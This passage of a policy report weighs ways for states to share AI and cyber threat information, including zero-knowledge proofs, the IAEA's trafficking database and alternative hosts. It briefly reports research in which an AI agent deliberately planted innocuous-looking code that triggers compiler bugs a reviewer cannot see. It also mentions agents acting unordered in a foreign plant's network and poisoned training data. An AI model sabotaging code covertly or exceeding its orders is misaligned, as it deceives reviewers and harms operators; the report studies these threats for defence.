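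At first, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. The hashed document contains the flaw's location, a description and the steps to reproduce it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. After Anthropic reports the flaw, it adds the status and severity ratings to the ledger. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw. Hashes stay in the ledger even if Anthropic withdraws a finding. If hashes could be deleted, a company could commit to thousands of guesses and keep only the right ones.

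A commitment shows that a document existed when the hash became public, but not that its contents are true. Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records and says they can be earlier than when it calculated or first listed the hashes. So an outsider who wants to prove when a hash appeared needs a saved copy of the ledger.

A state could commit to a classified warning in the same way, but it should hash each part separately. If one hash covers the whole report, the state cannot prove that the report included a mitigation without also releasing the rest, such as a paragraph about an informant. The state should also consider that if it kept a flaw secret and a foreign hospital was harmed as a result, opening the commitment would prove that it had known about the flaw.

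### Proving a claim without showing the evidence

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. In a toy example, the prover wants to show that it knows the exponent *x* for which 2<sup>*x*</sup> is 13 modulo 23, without revealing that *x* is 7.

1. The prover picks a random number, 4, and sends 2<sup>4</sup>, which is 16.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge from 0 to 10, such as 3.
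3. The prover answers with 4 + 3 × 7, or 25. It sends this as 3, because powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>3</sup> equals 16 × 13<sup>3</sup> modulo 23. Both are 8.

The answer reveals nothing about the 7 because the random 4 hides it. A prover that doesn't know the secret can prepare for only one of the 11 possible challenges, so it has a one in 11 chance of passing a round. Its chance of passing six rounds is less than one in a million.

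Modern systems can prove that an entire program ran correctly on a secret input. A state could use one to prove that it has a file that crashes a certain program, without showing the file. It could not prove that a foreign ministry ordered an attack if the evidence is an informant's word, because no program can check whether the informant told the truth.

#### Google's proof of a quantum attack

Google published a proof of this kind in March 2026, after its researchers found a way for a future quantum computer to break 256-bit elliptic curve encryption with fewer computing resources. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argued in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that publishing the details could help attackers, but that defenders needed estimates they could trust. Earlier demonstrations of zero-knowledge disclosure appear to have used only already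 public flaws. According to Babbush and Neven (2026) in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Google consulted the US government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

The secret input was a quantum circuit, the sequence of operations that performs the most important step of the attack. A program simulated the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the answers and counted the resources the circuit used. The proof showed that the program had finished without finding an error and that the counts were below the published limits. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one input in a thousand would have had about a one in 8,300 chance of passing.

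Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's software accepted. It was for a circuit that supposedly used no Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive type of quantum operation. The circuit actually used almost 6 million, while Google's circuits used at least 2.1 million. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that Google's program did not check its secret input properly, so the firm could hide operations from the count. The program also accepted operations that a quantum computer cannot perform.

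The cryptography had worked, but it had proved only that a faulty program ran. Outsiders could not have spotted the forgery by examining the circuit, because the proof kept the circuit secret. Google fixed the program, and the company's scientific claims still stood.

Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the French researcher André Schrottenloher matched Google's secret circuits about two months after the proof appeared, using ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, now thinks the team should have published openly. He argues that a proof draws attention to a problem, and that from it rivals learn a solution exists and criminals or hostile states learn whom to pressure for it.

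Two months of secrecy may still be enough for some software flaws. If the maker can release a fix in three weeks and users install it promptly, a proof of the flaw could persuade them to prepare while the details stay secret. This approach gives much less protection when the fix takes years, as changing encryption does.

#### Trusting the software

A state that receives a proof has to trust both the program that checks the claim and the compiler, the tool that turned that program's code into instructions a machine can run. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) tested 88 known compiler bugs on SP1, the proof system Google used, and 48 of them made a program give a wrong output that SP1 would still prove. The bugs rarely caused errors by accident. When the researchers built programs from 10 real projects with and without the bugs, they found no differences in output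 on the inputs they tried.

Deliberate misuse of known compiler bugs was easier. An AI agent looked for harmless-looking code changes that would trigger a known bug, and it succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, typically at a cost of about $40 each. In four of the 12 cases it found, the program produced a wrong output, and in the other eight the program failed on a valid input. A reviewer could read the changed code and find nothing wrong, because the error appeared only after compilation. Tan and colleagues therefore advise projects to track known bugs in their compilers.

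The proof systems also have flaws. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in systems already in use, and the maintainers have since fixed all of them. States could reduce the risk by agreeing on a public specification and writing their own programs to check proofs, so that one hidden bug would be less likely to make all of them accept a false proof.

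Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, because they cannot trust a computer that the inspected state supplies. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test that compares a warhead with a genuine one by passing neutrons through both. The inspected state secretly preloads each detector with the counts needed to bring a genuine warhead's reading up to an agreed total. If a genuine warhead would add 600 counts at one spot and the agreed total is 1,000, the state preloads 400. A matching warhead then produces a reading of about 1,000 everywhere, which reveals nothing about its design. The inspectors choose which detectors to use on which warhead, so the state cannot safely preload some of them to hide a fake. Researchers later tried the idea on metal cubes, using detectors that had no electronics to tamper with. The inspectors still need one warhead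 they are confident is genuine.

### Using these methods on classified networks

Even when the cryptography works, other states can learn something from the size of a state's list. If State A normally enters 200 addresses and one week enters 5,000, the others can guess that it has made a major discovery. State A can hide the change by always padding its list to 10,000 with random entries that will match nothing, but every run then takes as long as one with 10,000 real entries.

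Classified networks are harder to handle because states usually keep them disconnected from the internet. MISP supports "air-gapped" sharing, in which staff can carry files between disconnected systems. This would suit the version of the Canadian method that needs only one message from each participant. The more secure version takes five rounds, so an hourly comparison could run only once a week if an official needed a day to approve each transfer.

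Officials who approve transfers normally read what leaves the classified network. Here they would see only random-looking numbers and could not tell whether these concealed a list of addresses or the name of an informant, so they would have to inspect the original list and the program instead. A state could avoid this by first copying the less sensitive entries to an unclassified computer and comparing only those, but the entries that most need protection would be left out.

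## The International Atomic Energy Agency as host

An exchange needs a host organisation to run it, set its rules and keep its records. One candidate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Since 1995 the agency has run a database in which states tell one another about stolen, lost or smuggled radioactive material. These incidents embarrass governments, and the police may still be investigating them, so states have some of the same reasons to keep quiet about them as about cyber attacks.

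### How the Incident and Trafficking Database works

The IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023) set out how a state takes part. It joins by letter and names a point of contact, the official who sends and receives its reports. The official gathers information from the police, customs, the nuclear regulator, hospitals and scrapyards, then fills in an online form. Each state can give up to five people access. Some states classify this kind of information, so their points of contact need security clearance. States that don't belong to the agency can also join, and joining does not oblige a state to report anything.

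The form has two parts. Part 1 contains six basic facts:

- the date;
- the location;
- the incident's group, which shows whether it was connected with trafficking or malicious use (Group I), was not (Group III), or is still unclear (Group II);
- the type of incident, from a list of 14 that includes theft, loss and fraud;
- the material involved, if the state knows it;
- whether anyone has recovered the material.

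Part 2 is a short account of what happened. The agency split the form in 1996, a year after the database opened, so that a state could restrict the more sensitive part.

| Recipient | Part 1 | Part 2 | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating states | Yes | Yes, unless the reporting state restricts it | Quarterly bulletins and a detailed analysis every two years |
| International organisations such as INTERPOL | Yes | Never | Quarterly bulletins |
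| The public | No | No | Yearly totals and general trends |

The agency's nuclear inspectors and its emergency centre receive the same reports as participating states. If a state restricts Part 2 of its report, the inspectors and the centre see only Part 1 until the state lifts the restriction. Without this option, a state in dispute with the inspectors might fear that an honest report would become evidence against it. The state still has to trust the staff who run the database, who can see everything on the portal.

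Originator control also applies. States may use the reports only for official purposes and should not publish another state's data without its consent.

The right to restrict does not cover Part 1. If the date or place would expose a source, the state has to make the entry vaguer or not report at all. If each recipient had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the report, as in the earlier example, a report sent to 144 other states would have about a 95 per cent chance of leaking. A careful sender would therefore write Part 1 as if it were public.

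The IAEA treats the portal's contents as "Restricted Information", a category for material whose disclosure could harm the agency's interests or cause embarrassment, and keeps confidential documents elsewhere. Users log in with a password and a code, which they can receive by e-mail. This is reasonable protection for a tearline, but no intelligence service would put the report above the tearline there.

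### Thirty years of reports

The IAEA (2025) counted 147 incidents for 2024. Three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and it was unclear whether another 21 were. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the figures for 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 147 | 236 |
| Participating states that reported | 32 of 145 | 34 of 145 |
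| Total since 1993 | 4,390 | 4,626 |

The agency attributes the rise in 2025 to late reports of older incidents. The yearly count therefore depends partly on when states report incidents, so it is a poor guide to whether the problem is growing.

It is also unclear why the 113 other participating states reported nothing in 2024. Some probably had no incidents, and others may have had incidents and not reported them. A new exchange could distinguish between the two by asking every member for a short report each quarter, even if it only says "nothing to report". A state could still lie, but it could no longer leave incidents unreported through neglect.

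Failure to report matters most when an attacker has only a few victims. Suppose someone tampers with AI systems at nuclear plants in several participating states, and each victim state independently has a 22 per cent chance of reporting it, the share of states that reported anything in 2024. The agency needs at least two reports to see a pattern. The chance of getting them is about 68 per cent with ten victim states but only about 12 per cent with three. These figures are probably too low, because a state with a serious incident is more likely to report than a state picked at random.

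Even so, the public totals have produced a useful warning. According to Nuclear News, almost 55 per cent of the thefts and attempted thefts that states have reported since 1993 took place during authorised transport, and the share has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade. A government can respond by guarding its lorries better, without knowing who the victims were. But finding this pattern took many reports. The database holds 730 thefts and attempted thefts, and nobody has a comparable collection of attacks on AI systems.

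#### The 24-hour target

The database's rules encourage states to report incidents within 24 hours if they can, but the IAEA admits that states rarely do. An official first has to hear of the incident, check it, and get permission to release the information, and a criminal investigation can delay the details for much longer.

The delay does less harm with radioactive material than it would with cyber threats. A stolen radioactive source has the same serial number a month later, so a customs officer can still match it. A cyber exchange as slow as the database could still circulate useful techniques and mitigations, but many of its indicators would be out of date when they arrived.

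#### The separate system for emergencies

The agency has a faster channel, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE). Official contact points use this secure website, which is staffed around the clock, to exchange urgent information during a nuclear or radiological emergency, whether it results from an accident, negligence or a deliberate act. Treaties also require states to give early notice of some accidents, and a voluntary report to the database does not fulfil that duty.

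The IAEA keeps the two systems separate and stresses that the database is not an alert system, although a state may appoint the same person as its contact for both. An AI exchange would need the same division. If officials had to send urgent warnings using the form for the historical record, they would either delay the warning to complete the form or fill the record with guesses.

### An AI incident in the same form

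In a hypothetical case, State G has one nuclear power plant, which uses an AI model to predict when its cooling pumps will wear out. An outside supplier trained the model on years of sensor readings. In March 2026 an engineer opens a pump that the model rated as healthy and finds it badly worn, and the plant discovers that someone altered the training records. No pump has failed and no radioactive material has left the site. In May an allied intelligence service tells State G that a foreign military unit broke into the supplier's network.

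State G would probably have nowhere to report this today, because the database is for material that has escaped regulatory control and USIE is for emergencies. But the form needs only modest changes.

| Field in the database | Adapted field | State G's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Date | When the owner found the problem | First half of 2026 |
| Location | Region and sector | Energy; region withheld |
| Group | Evidence of intent | Group II, unclear |
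| Type | Attack on an AI system, AI-enabled attack, unordered action by an AI agent, or hoax | Attack on an AI system, with the ATLAS number for poisoned training data |
| Material | Kind of AI system and its task | A model that predicts wear in machinery |
| Recovered? | Contained? | Yes; staff inspect the pumps by hand |
| None | Mitigation | Compare a sample of the model's forecasts with hand inspections |
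| Part 2: summary | The same | Restricted: the supplier's name, the altered records, how the plant traced the change |

The ally's report does not appear on the form. State G would need the ally's consent to use it, and other plants can protect themselves without it.

Giving a location is riskier here than it is for lost material, which can turn up anywhere. Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates each have one nuclear power plant, so an entry that gave the country and the type of site would identify the victim. The database's search tool sorts incidents into six world regions, but even a region can be too narrow, since Africa, one of the six, has only one working nuclear power plant, in South Africa. State G therefore gives only the sector.

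The choice of group can also reveal secret information. In March the engineers know that the records changed but not why, so Group II is accurate. After the ally's report, State G has good reason to move the incident to Group I. But if the engineers have found nothing new, anyone who notices the change can guess that an intelligence service supplied the explanation. State G should wait to make the change until it has evidence of intent that it would be willing to show, such as the supplier's own logs.

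Mitigation needs its own field in Part 1. The database's six required facts include no advice. This matters little when a state is looking for a missing radioactive source, but when a model has been tampered with, other states mostly want advice. If State G put that advice in the summary and then restricted the summary, no recipient could act on the report.

The supplier's name is harder to handle because other plants may have bought the same model. State G could ask the supplier to warn its customers privately, although that assumes the supplier will cooperate and the attackers no longer read its messages. Or State G could rely on the database's list of points of contact, officials whom the agency encourages to deal with each other directly. An official in State H who reads the restricted entry could call State G's official and ask whether the supplier is one that State H uses. State G can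 then decide whether to answer each state individually.

#### Incidents without an attacker

The database could be better than many cyber security systems at handling cases where an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered, because most of its entries have no attacker. About 68 per cent (3,147 of 4,626) belong to Group III, and reporting a Group III incident does not accuse anybody. If a company's agent strayed into a foreign plant's network, the company's government could report this as a Group III incident.

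Two other features are worth copying. States can report minor but frequent incidents in a quarterly batch, which would suit the clumsy attempts to mislead a chatbot that a large operator might see every day. They can also report frauds, in which a seller passes off harmless material as nuclear. The AI equivalents would be offers to sell a stolen model that does not exist, or false claims to have taken over a plant's systems. Knowing that another state has already exposed a hoax can save a defender days of work.

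### What the agency does on AI and computer security

In its Nuclear Security Series guidance, the agency calls on states to protect sensitive information and the computer systems that hold it. It also has a coordinated research project on protecting AI applications. In such projects, institutes in different countries study a common problem.

The IAEA's largest recent event on the subject was the third International Conference on Computer Security in the Nuclear World, held in Vienna from 11 to 15 May 2026. The themes listed in the IAEA's *CyberCon 2026* included threats and risks, and the effect of new digital technologies. The conference was open to regulators, plant operators, companies and researchers. On its *International Conference on Computer Security in the Nuclear World* page, the agency encouraged participants not to discuss sensitive nuclear security information. That was sensible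 advice for such an open meeting, but it limited the conference to matters that states were already willing to make public.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), a research and training organisation, held a panel there on regulating AI and computer security at nuclear sites. According to VCDNP (2026), the panellists came from the agency, the Emirati regulator and national laboratories in the United States and Australia. They discussed new AI models that can find software flaws, and how hard it is for a regulator to check a model whose decisions nobody can readily explain. They wanted regulators to push for systems that are secure by design and keep working when one part fails. They pointed to technical meetings, workshops and partnerships as part of the agency's role, and stressed the importance of coordinated research projects.

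Mara Zarka of the VCDNP presented a paper she wrote with her colleague Sarah Case-Lackner. She warned that AI systems anyone can buy could make attacks on nuclear facilities more feasible and more dangerous, though defenders could also use AI, for instance to detect malware. She recommended, among other things, setting up informal channels for different groups to talk about the use of AI, which suggests that the existing channels are inadequate.

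The VCDNP's account of the conference describes discussion and advice but no agreement to exchange incident reports. The centre has continued the work itself. Its *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* describes a June workshop for specialists in cyber security, nuclear security and AI. A virtual workshop followed in October on how people's interactions with AI affect insider risk.

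Much of the agency's interest in AI is unrelated to sharing threat information. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy looked at how reactors could power data centres and how AI could help build and run reactors. This work doesn't rule out an exchange on threats, but the two would have to compete for money and staff.

#### The General Conference of September 2026

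A new task for the agency would ideally start with a resolution of its General Conference, the yearly meeting of all its members. According to the IAEA, a committee of all members tries to reach consensus on each draft resolution. If the committee can't agree, the draft can still go to the full conference for a decision.

This process seems to have broken down in September 2026. РИА Новости's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, quotes Russia's mission in Vienna as saying that members had not agreed on any of the conference's five traditional resolutions. These set priorities for the agency's staff, and one of them covers nuclear security, where a request to work on AI threats would naturally go. The account deserves some caution because it comes from one government, which has its own disputes at the agency.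 The conference did adopt at least one other text. Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports that Egypt's foreign ministry announced the adoption of its resolution on inspections in the region.

If the Russian account is right, the agency's staff can presumably continue work that members approved in earlier years. They would find it harder to start new, politically sensitive work, because they could not cite a new request from members.

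### Why the agency is a plausible host

The agency's biggest advantage is its broad membership. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency had 180 member states in 2025, 153 of which sent representatives to that year's General Conference. Members include rivals such as India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, Russia and Ukraine, and China and the United States, but not North Korea. Few of these members would join an exchange run by a rival's intelligence service.

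The agency also has a legal basis for passing information between states. Its statute authorises it to foster the exchange of information on peaceful nuclear activities and to serve as an intermediary among its members. It would not need new confidentiality rules, because states have used the two-part form for thirty years. They know from experience what happens to a report after they send it, whereas a new organisation could only promise how it would handle one.

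The agency's technical staff know how nuclear plants work. A cyber security firm might treat a false reading from a pump sensor as a minor data error, but a nuclear engineer would ask what the operator did next. The agency also trains new points of contact and keeps their details up to date, which matters because an outdated contact list could ruin an exchange just as a leak could.

The International Atomic Energy Agency can move quickly when its members want something. Its Board of Governors, a smaller group of members that oversees its work, asked for the trafficking database in March 1995, after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. On 3 August, less than five months later, the agency invited states to send reports.

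The database has also expanded beyond its original scope. It began with trafficking, and in 2000 the points of contact recommended extending it to other unauthorised activities. Extending it again to cover computer incidents at nuclear sites would be a bigger step, because a tampered model is not radioactive material, but the earlier expansion sets a precedent.

### Why states might choose another host

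The agency exists for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Its statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. It could not run an exchange on attacks against nuclear weapon systems, so rival states would have to discuss those attacks with one another directly.

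The VCDNP argues that progress does not require anyone to discuss the details of weapons. This is persuasive for technology that military and civilian operators share. Armed forces and power companies can buy the same software, and both have to ask where their training data came from. If State G warned other civilian plants about tampered maintenance models, a navy that used a similar model could check it without telling anyone. The agency would not need to know whether the navy had done so. This approach fails when a weakness exists only in a military system, because no civilian report would mention it.

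The agency's limited reach is a more serious objection than the military one, because most targets of AI-enabled attacks are not nuclear facilities. State D's image classifier would be outside the agency's remit because it is military. The two hospitals in State B would also be outside it, unless the attackers had caused the loss of a radioactive source from a cancer ward. AI developers, whose records an exchange would need, have few dealings with nuclear regulators. The officials who report to the database need to know about radiation detectors and units of measurement, so a state would have to find other people to report AI and cyber threats or train the ones it has.

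The agency opened its database quickly but improved it slowly. For years its staff wanted to show which incidents were connected with trafficking, but they had no suitable definition of the word until 2015, twenty years after the launch. The points of contact asked in 2006 for a website for sharing reports, and it opened in 2011. States could still report by fax until 2017. Larger changes take even longer. Members agreed in 1999 to add eight seats to the Board, but according to the VCDNP the amendment has still not entered into force. Before it can, 90 per cent of those voting in both the Board and the General Conference must approve a list that assigns every member to a region. This pace could be a problem for sharing information about AI threats, because attackers' use of AI has changed a good deal in the past year alone.

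Disputes among members could hurt an AI exchange by blocking decisions and making states reluctant to report. In September 2026 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a vote of 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. The resolution asked the Director General to report the matter to the United Nations Security Council, and Iran blamed the situation on American and Israeli aggression. That same month, according to РИА Новости, Iran called for the agency to suspend the United States. War also takes up the leadership's time. In June the Director General told the Board that a drone strike had damaged an electrical installation at the Emirati nuclear plant, forcing the plant to use backup diesel generators, according to the IAEA (2026).

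A state that suspects a fellow member of an attack will hesitate to tell that member about the damage. The database offers only limited help, because a state can restrict Part 2 only for all recipients at once, and the form has no setting that hides the summary from a single state. The agency does send some analysis to a single state. Before a major public event such as an international sports tournament, it can prepare a report that only the host country may download, and then remove the report. An AI exchange could use that method to warn a state whose supplier appears in someone else's report.

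The agency looks suited to a narrow job. It could keep a record of AI-related incidents at civilian nuclear sites, with a mitigation in every entry, and circulate it to states that would not accept one another as hosts. That would help State G's neighbours but not organisations outside the nuclear sector, such as hospitals. Before the whole membership debates the rules, the agency could run a pilot among willing states to see whether they report anything.

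### The Cyber-Nuclear Forum

Plant operators can also share what they know without going through governments. The operator-run Cyber-Nuclear Forum brings together people who protect nuclear facilities from cyber attacks. It began under the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and moved in 2024 to the World Institute for Nuclear Security, a professional organisation based in Vienna.

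An operator can usually speak more freely about its own plant than a diplomat can. In State G's case, the engineer who opened the pump could, with the company's permission, tell colleagues abroad how she noticed the fault. She would not need a resolution or a point of contact. She could also answer their questions, which is not possible with a form. This is close to the informal channel that Zarka recommended in May.

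| | The agency's database | The Cyber-Nuclear Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States | Operators |
| Best suited to | An official record and long-term trends | Practical experience and quick questions |
| Who must approve a disclosure | The government | The company, and the government if the law requires it |
| What it is likely to miss | Incidents that companies never report to the state | Anything known only to an intelligence service |

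An operators' forum works only as well as its members trust one another, and companies from rival states may not want to take part in the same forum. The engineer also doesn't know about the ally's report, so if the attackers were about to tamper with a second supplier, only State G's government could warn the other plants.

The two channels could support each other. State G's government could approve a short text that describes the mitigation but not the attacker, enter it in the agency's record, and let the plant give it to the forum. The engineer could answer questions about pumps, but she should not know about the military unit. If she did, a colleague's innocent question about who was responsible could put her in a difficult position.

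## Other possible hosts and how they compare

The IAEA could serve nuclear plants, but hospitals, AI developers and armed forces would need another host. Several organisations already pass cyber threat information between states, police forces or companies, and proposals for new ones that deal with AI have appeared since mid-2026.

### Criteria for a host

Six questions help to compare the candidates:

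- Who belongs to it?
- What does its mandate cover?
- Can it hold secret material?
- How quickly can it pass on a warning?
- Do its staff or members understand attacks that involve AI?
- Who can block a decision?

A host's membership matters most to states with few close allies. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) reports that a ransomware attack in November 2022 severely disrupted Vanuatu's government for months. Vanuatu does not belong to the Five Eyes, NATO or the European Union, so it depends on wider forums or a friendly neighbour for warnings.

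Speed matters because attackers are getting faster. The Paris Peace Forum cites a review by the security firm Palo Alto Networks of more than 750 serious incidents. In the fastest of them, attackers took a median of 72 minutes from breaking in to copying data out. An international body is unlikely to act quickly enough to protect the first victim, but it may be able to warn later targets.

Vetoes become more likely as a group grows, just as leaks do. If each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, and one objection is enough to stop it, a group of five would adopt the proposal about 95 per cent of the time, a group of 32 about 72 per cent, and a group of 193 about 14 per cent. Vetoes do the most harm when members are setting up an exchange or changing its rules, because once the rules exist, a state can usually send a report without asking the others.

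### The United Nations

The United Nations has 193 members and, since 2026, a permanent forum on cyber security, the Global Mechanism on information and communications technologies. The forum replaced a series of temporary groups and held its first substantive session in July. It meets in full once a year and decides by consensus, which EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes as a de facto veto for every state. It also has two smaller groups, one on specific security problems and one on building states' capabilities. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled their first meetings for 7–11 December.

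The Mechanism inherited a directory of points of contact that opened in May 2024 and includes more than 100 states. Each state can name a diplomat and a technical specialist, and UN staff test the directory by sending messages that the contacts have to answer. The directory contains no threat information, but in the invented hospital case, State C's cyber agency could use it to find the right official in State A and ask what to check.

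States that disagree about much else want the directory to work better. In March 2026, the Arab Group, the European Union and the Pacific Islands Forum were among those who urged rapid progress on it, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Russia called for improvements in July, although it also wanted legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). EU Cyber Direct sees turning the directory into a working tool for crises as one of the Mechanism's more plausible early achievements.

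Some states want the UN to hold threat information as well. Kenya has proposed a repository of common threats, and in February 2025 Indonesia called for a portal to help states share information. A repository could describe techniques and mitigations in general terms. State A could safely release that much to every UN member. The repository should probably have no field for the attacker, because states are likely to dispute who was responsible. At the meeting where Indonesia spoke, China accused the United States of systematic attacks on its critical infrastructure, and North Korea rejected accusations from South Korea. Argentina argued that each state has the authority to define what counts as a threat, so states might also disagree about what belongs in the repository.

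The Mechanism's first decisions on outside experts show how easily a few states can block something. States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part, and a single objection, with no reason given, was enough to exclude an applicant. If all 193 members had objected independently and at the same rate, each would have had to object to only about one applicant in 250 to block that many. The real objections probably came from far fewer states. According to EU Cyber Direct, many of the excluded applicants were the operators and researchers who know most about attacks. The thematic groups might still hear from them, but delegations disagree about whether the rules allow it.

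The Mechanism is better placed than its predecessor to deal with AI, which was outside the earlier group's mandate. Its first chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. But Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress could be slow if states take consensus to mean unanimity. States can already use the directory, whereas a repository would need an agreement that any state could block.

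### The AI institutes' network

The network of AI safety institutes that Thurnherr wrote about has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. Its members are the European Union and nine states, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya. China is not a member.

The institutes in the network mainly exchange test methods and results. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested AI agents in several languages for cyber risks, fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This work could help a threat exchange, because an institute that knows how a model behaves under attack can tell whether a reported technique would work on it. But the institutes don't run hospital networks or watch for intrusions, and they share no system for classified material.

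The new name suggests that members see measurement science as their shared task, so they may not want to handle urgent warnings. Checking the evidence behind a warning would suit them better. If State A reported a way for attackers to get round a model's safeguards, two institutes could try it and tell the other members only whether it worked. Those members would have to trust the result, as with the evaluation methods discussed earlier.

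### The Five Eyes and NATO

The Five Eyes can exchange far more sensitive material than any UN body, as Britain and the United States did over the encryption threat of December 2026. The alliance has no large central organisation to run exchanges among its members, so agencies deal with their counterparts under originator control. This works well for five states with decades of shared procedures but would be hard to extend to fifty.

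NATO has 32 members, its own classification rules, and its own networks for secret material. Its cyber defenders helped develop MISP and use it to exchange technical indicators. NATO could also handle cases that the IAEA's civilian mandate excludes. For example, if State D were a member, it could warn other members' armed forces about the tampered images that misled its vehicle classifier. It could also name the labelling company, since several of those forces may have bought images from it.

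Political decisions at NATO need the agreement of all members, but technical staff can exchange indicators under existing rules. The bigger problem is trust, because a report that goes to the whole alliance reaches 32 governments. State D might therefore give NATO the file fingerprints and tell only State F how it found out about the operation. Many hospitals, software makers and friendly states have no access to NATO's networks.

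### The European Union's networks

The European Union has a network of national incident response teams for technical cooperation, and a separate network, EU-CyCLONe, in which officials coordinate during large cyber crises. The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, supports both.

The EU system's main advantage is that companies have to report. Under the NIS2 directive, important organisations in sectors such as health and energy must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. A hospital that suffers an AI-enabled attack therefore has to report it even if nobody yet knows that AI was involved. If an incident affects other member states, the national authorities inform them where appropriate. Every three months, each state sends ENISA a summary with anonymised and aggregated data.

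The directive does not require states to supply information whose disclosure would harm their essential security interests, so it cannot make an intelligence service reveal what it knows. Companies' reports also describe what the victim saw, which may not include the attacker's use of AI. ENISA has its own reasons to want better evidence, having warned in November that AI was industrialising cyber attacks and shortening the time attackers take to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026).

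The networks are for EU members, but the directive lets the Union make agreements for other countries to join particular activities. This could be a practical way to widen an exchange, because new participants would join teams that already work together. They would still have to satisfy the EU that they protect information properly.

### INTERPOL and FIRST

INTERPOL connects the police of 196 countries through a secure network. A country that adds a record to INTERPOL's databases keeps control of it and can restrict which countries see it. A country with one hostile neighbour may therefore find INTERPOL easier to use than the IAEA's trafficking database.

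INTERPOL can help with ordinary crime, but its mandate excludes activities of a political, military, religious or racial character. The hypothetical hacking group works for a foreign military. State A could ask INTERPOL to circulate a report of the break-ins as crimes, but a report that named the military unit would probably fall outside the mandate. If the country behind the attack is also a member, State A would have to prevent that country's police from seeing the record.

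In a contribution to the Paris Peace Forum's white paper, INTERPOL describes AI mainly as speeding up existing crimes, such as phishing, online scams and ransomware. It considers how AI changed a crime a more useful question than whether the criminals used it. It also wants common terms, structured reports and trusted channels that protect investigations and sensitive techniques. Cyber defenders need much the same things, although police may want to delay a public warning.

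FIRST brings together more than 700 incident response teams from governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries, so a warning can go directly to someone who knows what to do with it. Its members use the Traffic Light Protocol and can exchange indicators through MISP. They can ask each other for help without needing a resolution or going through diplomats.

FIRST cannot hold classified information. It is also not entirely free of politics, and it suspended teams from Russia and Belarus in 2022 after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. States that want to keep communicating with rivals therefore cannot rely on FIRST alone. For technical warnings that State A has already cleared for release, it may be the quickest available way to reach many recipients.

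### Exchanges among AI companies

AI developers see attackers' prompts, which most of these organisations don't. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the member companies announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI.

This kind of exchange could help when an attacker moves between models. Suppose the group that attacked the hospitals loses its account with one developer and opens an account with another. The first developer could share the pattern of the group's requests with the second without naming the hospitals, which it may not know about. The second could then search its own records for that pattern.

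Governments are not members of the Forum, and a warning shared only among developers does not help targets such as hospitals. The arrangement also leaves out some companies whose models attackers use, and it does not cover open-weight models that attackers run themselves. Because developers compete, they may hold back technical details that would help a rival build a better model.

#### A US fusion centre

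Companies and governments each lack information that the other has. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI Threat Fusion Center, a classified channel between the US government and AI companies. She says that information about how hostile actors try to acquire and use dangerous AI capabilities stays behind "highly classified walls", out of sight of the companies that could act on it. Her main example of the lack of shared facts is the government's decision to block Mythos 5 in June 2026 for a reason that Anthropic disputed. Hersman calls the process a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went.

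She thinks sharing information about biological misuse will be harder than sharing information about cyber attacks. Cyber attacks are common, and organisations for sharing unclassified information about them already exist. Cases of biological misuse are rare, and government and industry have no ready-made way to share information about them. A centre that handled only cyber threats would therefore leave out some of the information companies most need from the government.

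Other American researchers have made related proposals. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants a single federal point for information about AI risks, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share intelligence with developers. Hersman also acknowledges that trust between government and companies is low after the Mythos dispute. A company might worry that the government would use an incident it reported as a reason to block its model. The government could ease that fear by separating the centre from the officials who restrict models. The IAEA similarly lets states keep some details from its nuclear inspectors.

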